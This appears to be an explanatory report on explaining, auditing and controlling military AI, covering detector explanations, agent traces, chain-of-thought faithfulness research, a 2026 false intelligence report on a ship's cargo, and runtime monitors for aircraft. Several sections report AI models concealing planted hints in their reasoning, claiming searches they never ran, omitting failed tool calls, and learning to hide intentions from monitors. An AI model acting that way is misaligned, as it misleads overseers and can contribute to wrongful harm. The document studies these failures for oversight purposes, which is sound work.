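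Rudin's alternative is a model whose calculation people can follow. Suppose a program gives 4 points for a turret, 3 for a gun barrel and 3 for a hot engine, and raises an alert at 7. A tractor with a hot engine should get 3 points, which is too few for an alert. If the program flags a tractor, the investigator can see that it must have wrongly counted a turret, because a barrel and a hot engine together give only 6 points.

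But the program needs a way to find the turret. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and no one has written a readable rule that reliably recognises turrets in them. If a neural network does that job, part of the decision is opaque again. The design still helps, because it narrows the unexplained part from why the system raised an alert to why the network detected a turret, and engineers can test turret detection separately. Another design compares parts of a new image with stored parts of training images and shows the user the matches. But the matches depend on the network's measure of similarity, which may differ from the user's.

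The usual objection to readable models is that they lose accuracy. DARPA's programme used a well-known chart that ranks deep learning highest for performance and lowest for explainability, with decision trees at the opposite end. The chart is labelled "notional" and illustrates an expectation without any measurements. Rudin disputes that this trade-off exists in general, particularly for data with meaningful fields such as speed, heading and identification code. Researchers on MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support* project, which has US Air Force funding, are also trying to build explainable models because, they say, current explanation techniques "tend to be untrustworthy".

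The case for a readable model is therefore strong for software that ranks entries in a target database and weaker for a detector that works from raw images. A force can measure how many more vehicles a readable detector would miss. If each mission had 50 vehicles to find, a readable detector that found 85% of them would miss an average of 2.5 more per mission than an opaque one that found 90%. Commanders could weigh that loss against the ability to find out why the detector flagged a tractor.

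### Using a system that nobody can explain

Some philosophers reply that forces can use opaque systems responsibly without being able to explain the systems' decisions. Wood argues that predictability matters more than explanation to the soldier in the field. Someone who knows when a weapon works and when it fails can use it properly without knowing why, just as a driver need not understand an engine. Nobody can read an explanation while an unsupervised weapon is operating. An explanation given beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and light in which the weapon might encounter a target, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete. Wood also fears that explanations could persuade commanders that anyone can operate the system, and so weaken the training that makes its use safe.

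Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, develops this by comparing opaque systems to military dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind but has trained with the dog, watched it fail, and can sense when it is about to misbehave. People who work with an opaque system should likewise take part in its training, try to trick it, and accept responsibility for releasing it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that experienced people notice things that no rule covers. A system may correctly identify an enemy soldier whom a force may lawfully attack, but miss a reason to hold back.

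The two truck detectors show that the argument from testing depends on which cases the tests include. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without an error, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate in those conditions is below 0.1%. But both detectors would pass 3,000 tests in which trucks and tracks always appear together, and detector B would then flag the first civilian truck beside old tracks. To include that case, a tester has to suspect that a detector relies on the tracks, and a heat map or a probe is a good way to find signs of this. Wood accepts that explanations help designers and troubleshooters, so the disagreement is about how useful they are to the soldier.

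The comparison with dogs fails in several ways, some of which Wood acknowledges. A fault in a networked system can spread to many weapons at once, while a dog's mistake does not spread to other dogs. A machine's mistake is also more likely to indicate a wider failure that needs repair. A handler's experience depends on seeing the dog's mistakes, but an analyst seldom learns about the vehicles a detector missed. And when engineers retrain a model overnight, as they did with Maven's in 2022, the analyst's experience with the old model may no longer apply.

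Another objection concerns accountability. In The Forge, a website of the Australian Department of Defence, Nicholas Carroll argued in February 2026 that commanders must be able to justify their decisions to subordinates, peers and the public, as Australian military ethics doctrine expects. That standard is at risk if they cannot account for the software's conclusion. Wood answers that people are also opaque, and soldiers trust one another every day. But a commander can question an analyst, ask to see the photograph and compare the answer with what the analyst said yesterday. People also share enough experience to notice when a colleague's reason is strange.

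Outsiders face a harder problem because they may be unable to examine either the model or the tests. *Conflict Contestable Military AI* calls this a double black box, in which military secrecy surrounds a system that is already opaque. When a force cites test results to defend its use of a detector, it is asking the public to trust results it usually won't publish.

Test results can show that a detector errs only once in a thousand cases, but even complete and public results would not explain why a particular strike was wrong. If that error kills someone, the family will want to know what happened, and the engineers will need to know whether it will happen again.

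### What an investigator needs to have stored

To explain a decision months after a strike, an investigator needs the model, the input it received and permission to experiment on both. The log provides the settings and the original score, so the investigator can first check whether the stored copy of the model behaves like the one used in the field. Their options after that depend on their level of access.

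| Method | Access required |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, RISE, LIME, Shapley values, counterfactuals | Running the model on altered inputs |
| Gradient maps | The model's internal calculations |
| Similar examples | Internal features and the training images |
| Concept probes | Internal values, and new images with and without the concept |
| Randomised-model check | A copy whose parameters the investigator may change |

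The input has to be the raw data rather than a hash, because a hash cannot be edited. The model has to be the exact version that ran. Wood and Rebera note that engineers may replace a model within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing it, and that some systems could be allowed to rewrite their own programs during operation. If a system does rewrite itself, nobody can be certain afterwards which code was running unless the system saved a copy at each change.

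Permission is the easiest item for a purchasing office to overlook. A supplier may run the model on its own servers and return only a label, without the score. This makes even occlusion nearly useless, because covering part of the image can lower the score considerably before the label changes. A contract may forbid studying how the software works, or limit the number of queries, when a proper set of experiments can take thousands. Secrecy rules may keep the image and the model on separate networks. A ministry has to settle these terms before it buys the system, because a supplier has little reason to grant them after its software has contributed to a wrongful death.

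## Records and stated reasons in systems built on language models

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can write out a reason for its output on request, whereas finding the reason for a vehicle detector's label and score takes experiments. Armed forces use such models to summarise reports, search databases and draft recommendations. According to *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026), the US military used Anthropic's Claude until a dispute over restrictions ended the contract. An officer who asks such a system why it recommends watching a warehouse gets a clear paragraph in reply, often with citations.

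The model writes that paragraph in the same way as any other text. It calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training has made it likely to produce the kinds of reasons that people give for such recommendations, but nothing in the procedure ensures that these reasons match what produced the recommendation. If the officer asks for reasons only after the recommendation, the explanation cannot have influenced it.

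### What an agent's trace can establish

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model writes a request, such as a database search, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model continues from there, and the cycle repeats until the model writes an answer. The record of this process is called the agent's trace.

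Suppose an analyst asks an agent about a warehouse beside a river. The trace might contain the following parts.

| Part of the trace | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Is the suspected depot by the river in military use?" | What the analyst asked, and under which standing instructions | Whether the words "suspected depot" swayed the answer |
| Retrieved documents | A patrol report from March that mentions army trucks, and a satellite photo caption from June | Which text the model received | Which of it affected the answer, and whether it was true |
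| Tool calls | A search of the land registry that found nothing | What the agent did, in what order, and what came back | Why it ran this search and not another |
| Intermediate reasoning | "The trucks suggest a supply role" | What the model wrote before it answered | Whether this text describes what drove the answer |
| Answer | "Probably military, see the March report" | What the analyst could have read | Whether it is right, and why the model gave it |

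The order of events can rule out some causes. A typical language model calculates each token only from earlier text, so a document the agent opened after writing its conclusion cannot have caused that conclusion. Apart from rounding effects in the hardware, the answer depends only on the earlier text, the model's parameters, the settings and the random draws. A complete trace therefore lists every possible outside influence but does not show which ones affected the answer. The model may also have learned about the warehouse in training, in which case the documents may not have affected the answer at all.

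Many traces are incomplete. A long task can produce more text than the model can take in at once, so the software may replace the older part with a summary. An investigator needs the exact text the model received at each step, because the summary may omit a warning. Some suppliers also return only a summary of the intermediate reasoning and keep the original.

A language model's account of its own actions is no substitute for a record of them. An agent can write "I checked the land registry" without having sent a query. The software that runs the queries can log each one independently, and the registry may keep its own log. If neither log contains the query, the agent's statement is false.

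### Checking a citation and finding a cause

When a system cites a document, a reviewer can check provenance, which is whether the document exists and contains the claim, and causation, which is whether the document caused the system to give its answer. Anyone with access to the document can check provenance in a few minutes without using the model, but checking causation requires an experiment.

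The investigator stores all the text the model received before its answer, changes one thing in it, and has the model answer again. Because the model draws its tokens at random, the investigator runs each version many times. The results for the warehouse might look like this.

| Version of the text | Answers of "military" in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 |
| March report removed | 17 |
| "Suspected depot" changed to "building" | 4 |

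The report exists and mentions army trucks, so the citation passes the provenance check. But removing the report made almost no difference to the answers, while wording the question neutrally changed most of them. The agent had largely followed the analyst's suggestion and cited a document that fit it. An analyst who read only the answer would take it for independent confirmation of their suspicion.

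Conversely, a document can drive an answer without supporting it, for example if the model misreads "no army trucks" as a sighting. It can also do so without being cited. If two reports contain the same claim, removing only one may not change the answer, as with the two wheel tracks in the truck image, so the investigator has to remove both. Two reports that repeat the same informant are also a problem for provenance, because both citations pass the check but together provide only one piece of evidence.

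If an investigator edits some of the text and restarts the whole agent, the agent may run other searches and find other documents, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the edit. Rerunning only the last step from stored text avoids this problem but cannot show whether the analyst's wording influenced which documents the agent looked for. A full inquiry needs both kinds of rerun. Removing each of 40 retrieved documents in turn, with 20 runs per removal, takes 800 runs of the last step alone. These runs take little computing, but they require the supplier to still offer the same model and allow the queries.

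Provenance is more useful to a lawyer reviewing a decision. If the March report is reliable and still current, the officer had a reason to watch the warehouse, whatever caused the software's output. Causation matters more to the engineers who maintain the agent, because an agent that follows the wording of the question will repeat the error at the next building and cite a different source.

### Planting a hint

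Many newer models write out a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The answer can therefore depend on this text, which makes the text more promising as evidence than an explanation written after the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much the chain of thought reveals in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025).

Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to one of the options. One hint attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, another placed it in the question's metadata, and a third presented it as information from unauthorised access to a system. If a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had probably caused the change. The researchers then checked whether the model's chain of thought recorded its use of the hint.

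Some changes happen by chance, so the study corrected for them. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, first without a hint and then with one. With the hint, it switches to the hinted option on 220 questions and to each of the two other options on 10. About 10 of the 220 switches would probably have happened anyway, which leaves 210. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 55 cases, the corrected rate of mentioning it is 55/210, or 26%.

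In the real experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable parameters, in 39%. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. The passages that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

The experimenters knew the cause because they had inserted it themselves, as with a shortcut planted in an image network. But the design tests only one kind of failure. An explanation that includes the hint may also include reasons that played no part in the answer, and the score does not count those.

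### What later experiments found

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models that reason before answering mention such influences significantly more often than models that answer directly. It suggests that training with rule-based rewards may be the cause, though it lacked technical documentation for all the models. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence than an ordinary model's explanation, even if it is incomplete.

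The rate also depends on how researchers measure it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of influenced responses, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported 39%. The paper gives three likely reasons: its hints were more explicit, its automated judge accepted a broader range of statements as an acknowledgement, and the company that served the model may have updated it between the two studies. An inquiry into a strike would also be unsure whether the model had changed, unless someone had kept the exact version that ran.

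Even at the higher figure, about one in four influenced responses does not mention the influence. Suppose an improper suggestion in the prompt changes 300 of 1,000 recommendations, and the reasoning mentions the suggestion only when it changed the recommendation.

| Share of influences that the reasoning mentions | Influenced, mentioned | Influenced, not mentioned | All recommendations with no mention | Influenced share of those |
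|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 225 | 75 | 775 | 10% |
| 39% | 117 | 183 | 883 | 21% |

If a reviewer finds nothing suspicious in the reasoning, the estimated chance of improper influence falls from 30% to 10% or 21%, depending on the rate. This evidence can help someone choose which recommendations to check first, but it is far too weak to clear a recommendation that could lead to a strike.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines a further gap, between a model's reasoning and its final answer. An influence can appear in the reasoning but not in the answer. An officer who is shown only the answer may therefore miss it, and an investigator will miss it too if the software deleted the reasoning once the answer was ready.

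Planted hints are artificial, so researchers have also looked for mismatches without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini, a small model, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. A unit could run a similar test on its own agent without special access by asking in separate sessions whether the warehouse is military and whether it is civilian.

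Some evidence also favours written reasoning. In 2025, Sydney Von Arx, Amy Deng and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, repeated the hint experiment with hints that took several steps to work out. The models nearly always wrote down the steps, probably because a model can use a simple hint while calculating a single token but needs the written text as working memory for a long calculation.

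If that is right, a trace is more informative about some military tasks than others. An agent that works out whether a convoy could reach a bridge by dawn will probably have to write down distances and speeds, which a reviewer can check. But a phrase like "suspected depot" can sway an answer without any sign of this in the reasoning. Reviewers should therefore look for suggestive wording in the prompt and change it to see whether the answer changes.

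### Obstacles that the answer leaves out

Models can also omit facts about their own work. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that in two tests the new models were less likely than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

If an agent in a targeting office does not report that a search failed, its output could give false reassurance. For example, the agent may have to check a building against a list of hospitals that does not load. If it then writes "no hospitals identified nearby", the sentence is literally true but dangerously misleading. The agent's intermediate reasoning may not mention the failure either.

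This kind of omission is easier to catch than an unmentioned hint, because the tool log contains the error. Ordinary software can print all failed or empty searches from the log beside the answer, without relying on the model to report them. The display should distinguish a search that failed from one that ran and found nothing.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model against software that monitors its reasoning for misconduct can teach the model to hide its intentions (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). A force should therefore be cautious about such software.

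### Looking inside the model

If the written reasoning is incomplete, the obvious next step is to examine the model's internal values. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That method is correct, but it differs from the calculation the researchers had found.

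In 2026, Boppana, Ma and colleagues applied similar ideas to long passages of reasoning. In *Reasoning theater*, they trained probes, the simple classifiers described earlier, to predict a model's final answer from its internal values. On easy questions, the probes could often predict the answer well before the written reasoning revealed it. The text that followed looked like deliberation, although the answer was already largely settled. On hard questions, the answer emerged more gradually, and the written steps seemed to contribute more to it.

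An investigator can also use this to test whether the reasoning affected the conclusion. If the internal values already strongly indicate "military" before the model has written anything about the March report, the later discussion of the report probably did not produce the conclusion, and the investigator would still have to find out what did.

These methods are far from ready for use on a live decision. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2025 that their tracing method captured just a fraction of the model's calculation, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the results even for prompts of tens of words. If 50 words take three hours and the effort grows only in proportion to length, an answer from an agent that has read 40 documents of 500 words each, or 20,000 words in total, would take 1,200 hours to trace. Automation can shorten the work, but someone would still have to confirm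 the result by experiment.

Probes are fast enough to run during a mission, but each one detects only what its developers trained it to detect. A probe that detects when the model is following the user's suggestion needs labelled examples of this behaviour, and it may fail on military reports if the examples came from school examinations. The force also needs access to the model's internal values, which suppliers of closed commercial models do not normally give. A force that runs a model with downloadable parameters on its own computers has this access, though it may have to accept a less capable model.

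### A false report about a ship's cargo

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot's error nearly caused a military operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report had circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

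The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, using information from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

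Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers normally assume that an analyst has weighed the sources in such a report, but software produced this format, so it was not evidence that anyone had weighed them.

Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely, found the error and called off the operation. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued on its commercial voyage.

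The published accounts do not explain how the chatbot went wrong. Several causes would fit, and each would show up in a different record.

| Possible cause | Record that would expose it |
|---|---|
| The manifest listed something with both nuclear and ordinary uses, such as vacuum pumps, and the chatbot chose the alarming reading | The manifest entry beside the chatbot's answer |
| The chatbot mixed in information about another ship | The retrieved documents, with each ship's identification number |
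| Nothing that the chatbot received supported the claim | The full text it received, which a reviewer could search for any mention of nuclear parts |
| The chatbot expressed doubts that the final report left out | The text before and after the second use of AI |

The chatbot misidentified the cargo before the reformatting, so doubts lost in that step could explain why readers believed the claim, but not the error itself. A link from each claim in the report to the exact passage behind it would have exposed most of these errors. If the claim about nuclear components had linked to a manifest entry for ordinary pumps, or to nothing, any reader could have objected. This provenance check does not require knowing why the chatbot made the claim. It would not have helped if an intercepted message had itself been false.

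To find out why the chatbot misidentified the cargo, an investigator would need the analyst's exact question, since "Is this ship carrying nuclear components?" may lead to a different answer from "What is this ship carrying?" They would also need everything required to rerun the query with one item changed at a time. Officials could stop the boarding without any of this, but they might need it to prevent similar errors.

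Much about the episode remains unconfirmed. CNN relied on four anonymous sources. Two of them described armed personnel preparing to board, and one of those two and a third source described aircraft already in the air, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The Pentagon and the special operations command in the Pacific did not respond to CNN, according to Schuler. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported that US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, had not immediately responded to a request for comment either.

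CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and Ynet reports that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The type of system affects which records could exist, because a government system may keep every query on a classified network while a commercial account may not. The accounts also call the vessel a Chinese ship without specifying whether it flew a Chinese flag or only had Chinese owners. The flag would normally determine which state had jurisdiction over the ship on the high seas.

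The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination and says the chatbot made up its conclusion. CNN, as quoted by Slashdot, says more cautiously that the chatbot "inaccurately identified" the material, which could mean that it either invented the claim or misread a manifest. The difference matters for prevention because a better search tool might stop the chatbot from inventing cargo but would not stop it from misreading an ambiguous entry.

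According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection. Schuler likewise says that organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

### Labels on AI-generated intelligence

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, a US intelligence agency that analyses satellite images and other data about places, uses a standard label to warn readers when AI has generated an intelligence product. In 2025 its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that the agency was already distributing some products that no human had helped to make.

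The officials who planned the boarding learned late that AI had helped to produce the report. A label on the first page would have told them at once and might have led them to ask for the manifest hours or days earlier. But a label reserved for fully automatic products would not have applied, because an analyst had compiled and sent the report. Reports that people and software produce together are probably more common than fully automatic ones, and they are harder to label. If an agency marks every report in which AI corrected the spelling, readers will soon stop noticing the mark.

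A label also applies to the whole document, even if only one claim in it is wrong. The ship's name and position may have been correct, and only the cargo wrong. It would be more useful to mark each claim with its source, whether a person or a model derived it, and whether anyone had opened that source. A mark such as "Cargo: nuclear components. Derived by AI from the manifest. No analyst has checked this against the manifest." would have given an officer a specific reason to wait.

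Such marks have to stay with the text when it is copied. An officer may copy one sentence from a labelled report to a briefing slide, and a second model may summarise the slide for a commander. If the mark stays behind in the report, the commander sees an ordinary statement of fact. Software can attach the mark and the source link to the sentence as data, but this works only if every program that later handles the sentence supports the same format.

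## How a running system is limited, interrupted and withdrawn

People can often govern a system without knowing why it behaves as it does. Officials could call off the boarding of the Chinese ship without knowing why the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. In the same way, a force can turn a drone back at a border or pull a jet out of a dive.

A force has four ways to govern a running system.

| Mechanism | Example | What it depends on |
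|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | A munition may search one valley for 20 minutes | Someone foresaw the danger and wrote a limit for it |
| Automatic intervention | Separate software turns a drone back before it crosses a border | A sensor can detect the danger while a safe manoeuvre is still possible |
| Human intervention | A pilot switches off the AI and takes the controls | The person notices the problem and has enough time |
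| Withdrawal | A headquarters disables a faulty model and recalls its recommendations | Someone can find every copy |

### Limits set in advance

Before launch, a commander can restrict where a weapon operates, for how long, against what kind of target and how often it fires. Suppose a weapon is allowed to attack armoured vehicles in a two-by-two-kilometre area for an hour, and its detector mistakes tractors for tanks. The limits on area and time do not prevent it from hitting the first tractor inside the area. But if it is allowed to fire only once every 10 minutes, people have 10 minutes to see the wreck and stop the weapon. A weapon that fired every 15 seconds could hit 40 tractors in that time.

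The US Department of Defense requires enough testing to give confidence that weapons will complete engagements within the time and area that commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The Defense Innovation Board used the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges as a model. According to Brookings, the board suggested limits on the type or amount of force a system may use, separation between AI cyber systems, and several layers of authorisation.

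Limits can become outdated. A square that contained only soldiers at noon may contain refugees by two o'clock, so a short time limit makes the area limit safer. If the model that chooses targets also enforces the limits on where and when it may fire, one fault can defeat both functions.

### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers separate the two functions through runtime assurance, a design in which a simple, verified monitor can take control from a complex component that engineers cannot verify. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, and quote the computer scientist Lui Sha's summary of the idea, "using simplicity to control complexity". On an aircraft, it has four parts:

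1. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, flies the aircraft.
2. A monitor checks many times a second whether the aircraft is close to breaking a limit.
3. A verified fallback controller has a safe manoeuvre ready, such as levelling the wings and climbing.
4. A switch determines whether the network's commands or the fallback's commands reach the aircraft.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021) points out that a more complex network does not make the safety components harder to verify. Engineers can also change the network without verifying those components again, which suits a force that retrains models overnight. The paper warns that engineers still need some confidence in the network itself.

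The switch must act while the fallback can still recover. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it inevitably will, so a monitor that waits for contact would act too late. If a car's braking deceleration is a and its distance from the wall is d, it can stop in time only if its speed v satisfies v² ≤ 2ad. At a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the highest recoverable speed is 30 metres per second at 90 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second at 40 metres.

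Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, so the monitor only has to look up the current state. This calculation is very difficult for complex vehicles, so engineers often use a simple approximate shape that lies inside the true region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that one common shape, a fixed ellipsoid, is quick to check but conservative for nonlinear systems. As a result, the fallback takes over in many situations where the network could safely have continued. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the recovery manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position and switch to the fallback when the simulated path comes too close to a limit. This method adapts better to changing surroundings, but its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they extend.

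Designers also have to decide when the network regains control. If this happens as soon as the aircraft is safe, the network may steer towards the same limit again, and control may switch back and forth. A latched design keeps the fallback in control until a set condition is met, such as approval by a person. This is the more cautious choice for an armed drone, because the log records which limit triggered the switch but not why the network steered towards it.

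The standards organisation ASTM International covers this kind of design in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard offers runtime assurance as an alternative to proving before flight that a complex function is safe. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, its central test is whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe at every speed, altitude or other condition in which the complex function operates. If either is missing, the designers must add it or forbid operation in those conditions.

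### How much time a person needs

Suppose a drone flies at 200 metres a second straight towards a border 1,000 metres away, and its recovery manoeuvre takes 600 metres. The monitor takes 0.2 seconds to detect the danger. A person takes 2 seconds to react, and a remote operator loses another second to delays on the radio link.

| Who starts the recovery | Delay | Distance flown before it starts | Distance including the manoeuvre | In time? |
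|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor | 0.2 s | 40 m | 640 m | Yes |
| A pilot on board | 2.2 s | 440 m | 1,040 m | No |
| A remote operator | 3.2 s | 640 m | 1,240 m | No |

The longest delay that still works is (1,000 − 600)/200 = 2 seconds. To leave the decision to the remote operator, the force would have to sound the alarm at least 1,240 metres from the border. In a permitted area of 10 by 10 kilometres with an alarm at that distance from every edge, the drone could use only 57% of the area without setting it off, compared with 76% with automatic recovery.

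The margin shrinks quickly as speed increases, because at constant sideways acceleration the distance needed to turn grows with the square of the speed. At 250 metres a second, the manoeuvre takes about 940 metres and the monitor's delay adds another 50 metres, so even automatic recovery barely succeeds.

The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard required manufacturers setting the monitor's threshold to account for the total time needed to process sensor data, decide, begin the recovery and complete it, including any human response time.

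### Automatic recovery from a dive

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is an in-service example in which the untrusted controller is the human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident in which a student lost consciousness while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An instructor in another jet radioed the student three times to recover. During the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

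The system predicted the path of its own recovery manoeuvre and acted when that path came too close to the terrain, so it did not need to detect that the pilot was unconscious.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, perhaps because it is more recent. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates the system can prevent 98% of such crashes.

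The system was designed first to do no harm, second not to interfere with the pilot, and third to prevent collisions. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off, and they would then lose its protection.

In 1995, researchers studied when pilots would find an automatic recovery unnecessary by having them dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, engineers judged that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have acted. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or choose smaller safety margins for low flying. The design bars automatic recovery during landing and refuelling, and when a supporting component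 has failed. Without the rule on failed components, a faulty navigation unit could make the system roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

### AI pilots on the X-62A

The Air Force has used similar protections to test machine-learning agents on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carries human pilots. According to AFRL, AI agents flew it on 12 test flights in December 2022. The programme had made 21 flights by September 2023, when the X-62A flew mock dogfights against another F-16. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the tests involved more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software.

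Breaking Defense (2024), citing a DARPA video, reported that engineers had written safety algorithms for the AI and that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. This evidence is encouraging but limited. Even with no violations in 21 comparable flights, the true violation rate could be up to 13%, at 95% confidence, and these flights were not fully comparable because the software kept changing. The statement also omits how often the safety software or the pilots had to intervene, so the safe record could be due to their corrections rather than to the AI flying well.

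Later tests gave the AI harder tasks. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* describes more than 100 test points in which the company's software flew the X-62A to evade missiles. Pilots aboard could disengage the AI if necessary (The Aviationist, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent used live infrared data to intercept a T-38 jet 27 times over eight flights. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data.

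A parallel project that month tested improved safety rules to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users. The Air Force's own account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, mentions these tests but gives no results.

DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the standard fleet, modified with a kit that lets the pilot flip a switch to change between human and AI control. By September, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range. DARPA intends this work to support uncrewed combat aircraft, which will have no pilot on board to flip the switch. Their safety will therefore depend more on the radio link and the automatic monitor.

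### Which limits a machine can check

A geofence, a boundary that software enforces, is easy to check because the monitor needs only the aircraft's position. In a German cargo-drone project that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, crossing the geofence ends the flight so that the aircraft cannot continue over a populated area. Everyone agrees on what the rule means, but an enemy can still deceive the monitor with false navigation signals.

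The rule "Do not fire at the wrong object" is much harder to check. To detect a violation, the monitor would have to identify the object correctly, which is the problem the weapon's detector was supposed to solve. A second detector can catch some errors, but not those that both detectors make. If the second detector were reliable enough to overrule the first, it would make more sense to use it to choose the targets.

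Designers limit automatic firing with rules based on things the system can measure. A ship's defences might fire automatically only at objects faster than 600 metres a second. This protects an airliner, which cruises at about 250 metres a second, but it also prevents automatic fire at a cruise missile flying at the same speed. A rule against firing within 500 metres of a listed hospital does not protect hospitals missing from the list.

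A rule can also be too broad even when it is easy to check. In March 2003 a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members, after its software classified the aircraft as a missile. The British inquiry found that the criteria for classifying a target as a missile were too broad, so the software misclassified the jet even though it applied them correctly.

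ASTM's standard covers aircraft behaviour, not weapons, but applying its test to target selection would forbid automatic engagement wherever no verified monitor could detect a wrong target or no recovery was possible. Operators can sometimes divert a missile with a steering link to empty ground, but they cannot recall a shell.

### When stopping can kill

A false stop on a reconnaissance drone may mean losing a few photographs, but on an air-defence system it can leave people unprotected. An aircraft usually has a safe fallback, such as climbing, but a ship with a missile approaching has none, because the missile keeps coming if the ship ceases fire.

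Both firing and holding fire can cause deaths. Suppose an unidentified object is either a missile that would kill 40 sailors or an airliner with 290 people on board, and that firing would destroy it. If p is the probability that it is an airliner, firing causes an average of 290p deaths and holding fire causes 40(1 − p). Holding fire causes fewer deaths on average when p exceeds 40/330, or about 12%. The law of war does not let a commander decide by this calculation alone.

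The harm from false stops also depends on whether an enemy can cause them. If a fault disables the ship's defences for five minutes in every 100 hours, they are unavailable 0.08% of the time, and an attack at a random time will rarely coincide with an outage. But an enemy who learned how to trigger the stop could do so just before attacking.

Designers can reduce this risk by offering options between full automation and shutdown. The system might continue to fire automatically at fast objects on a collision course and require approval for everything else. Another ship could take over the defence while the crew restarts the faulty system. These options have to be ready in advance, because a crew with 12 seconds to act does not have time to work them out.

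### When the radio link fails

Jamming, terrain or a broken antenna can cut a vehicle off from its operator, so someone has to decide before launch what it will do if that happens.

| Behaviour | When it works | How it can go wrong |
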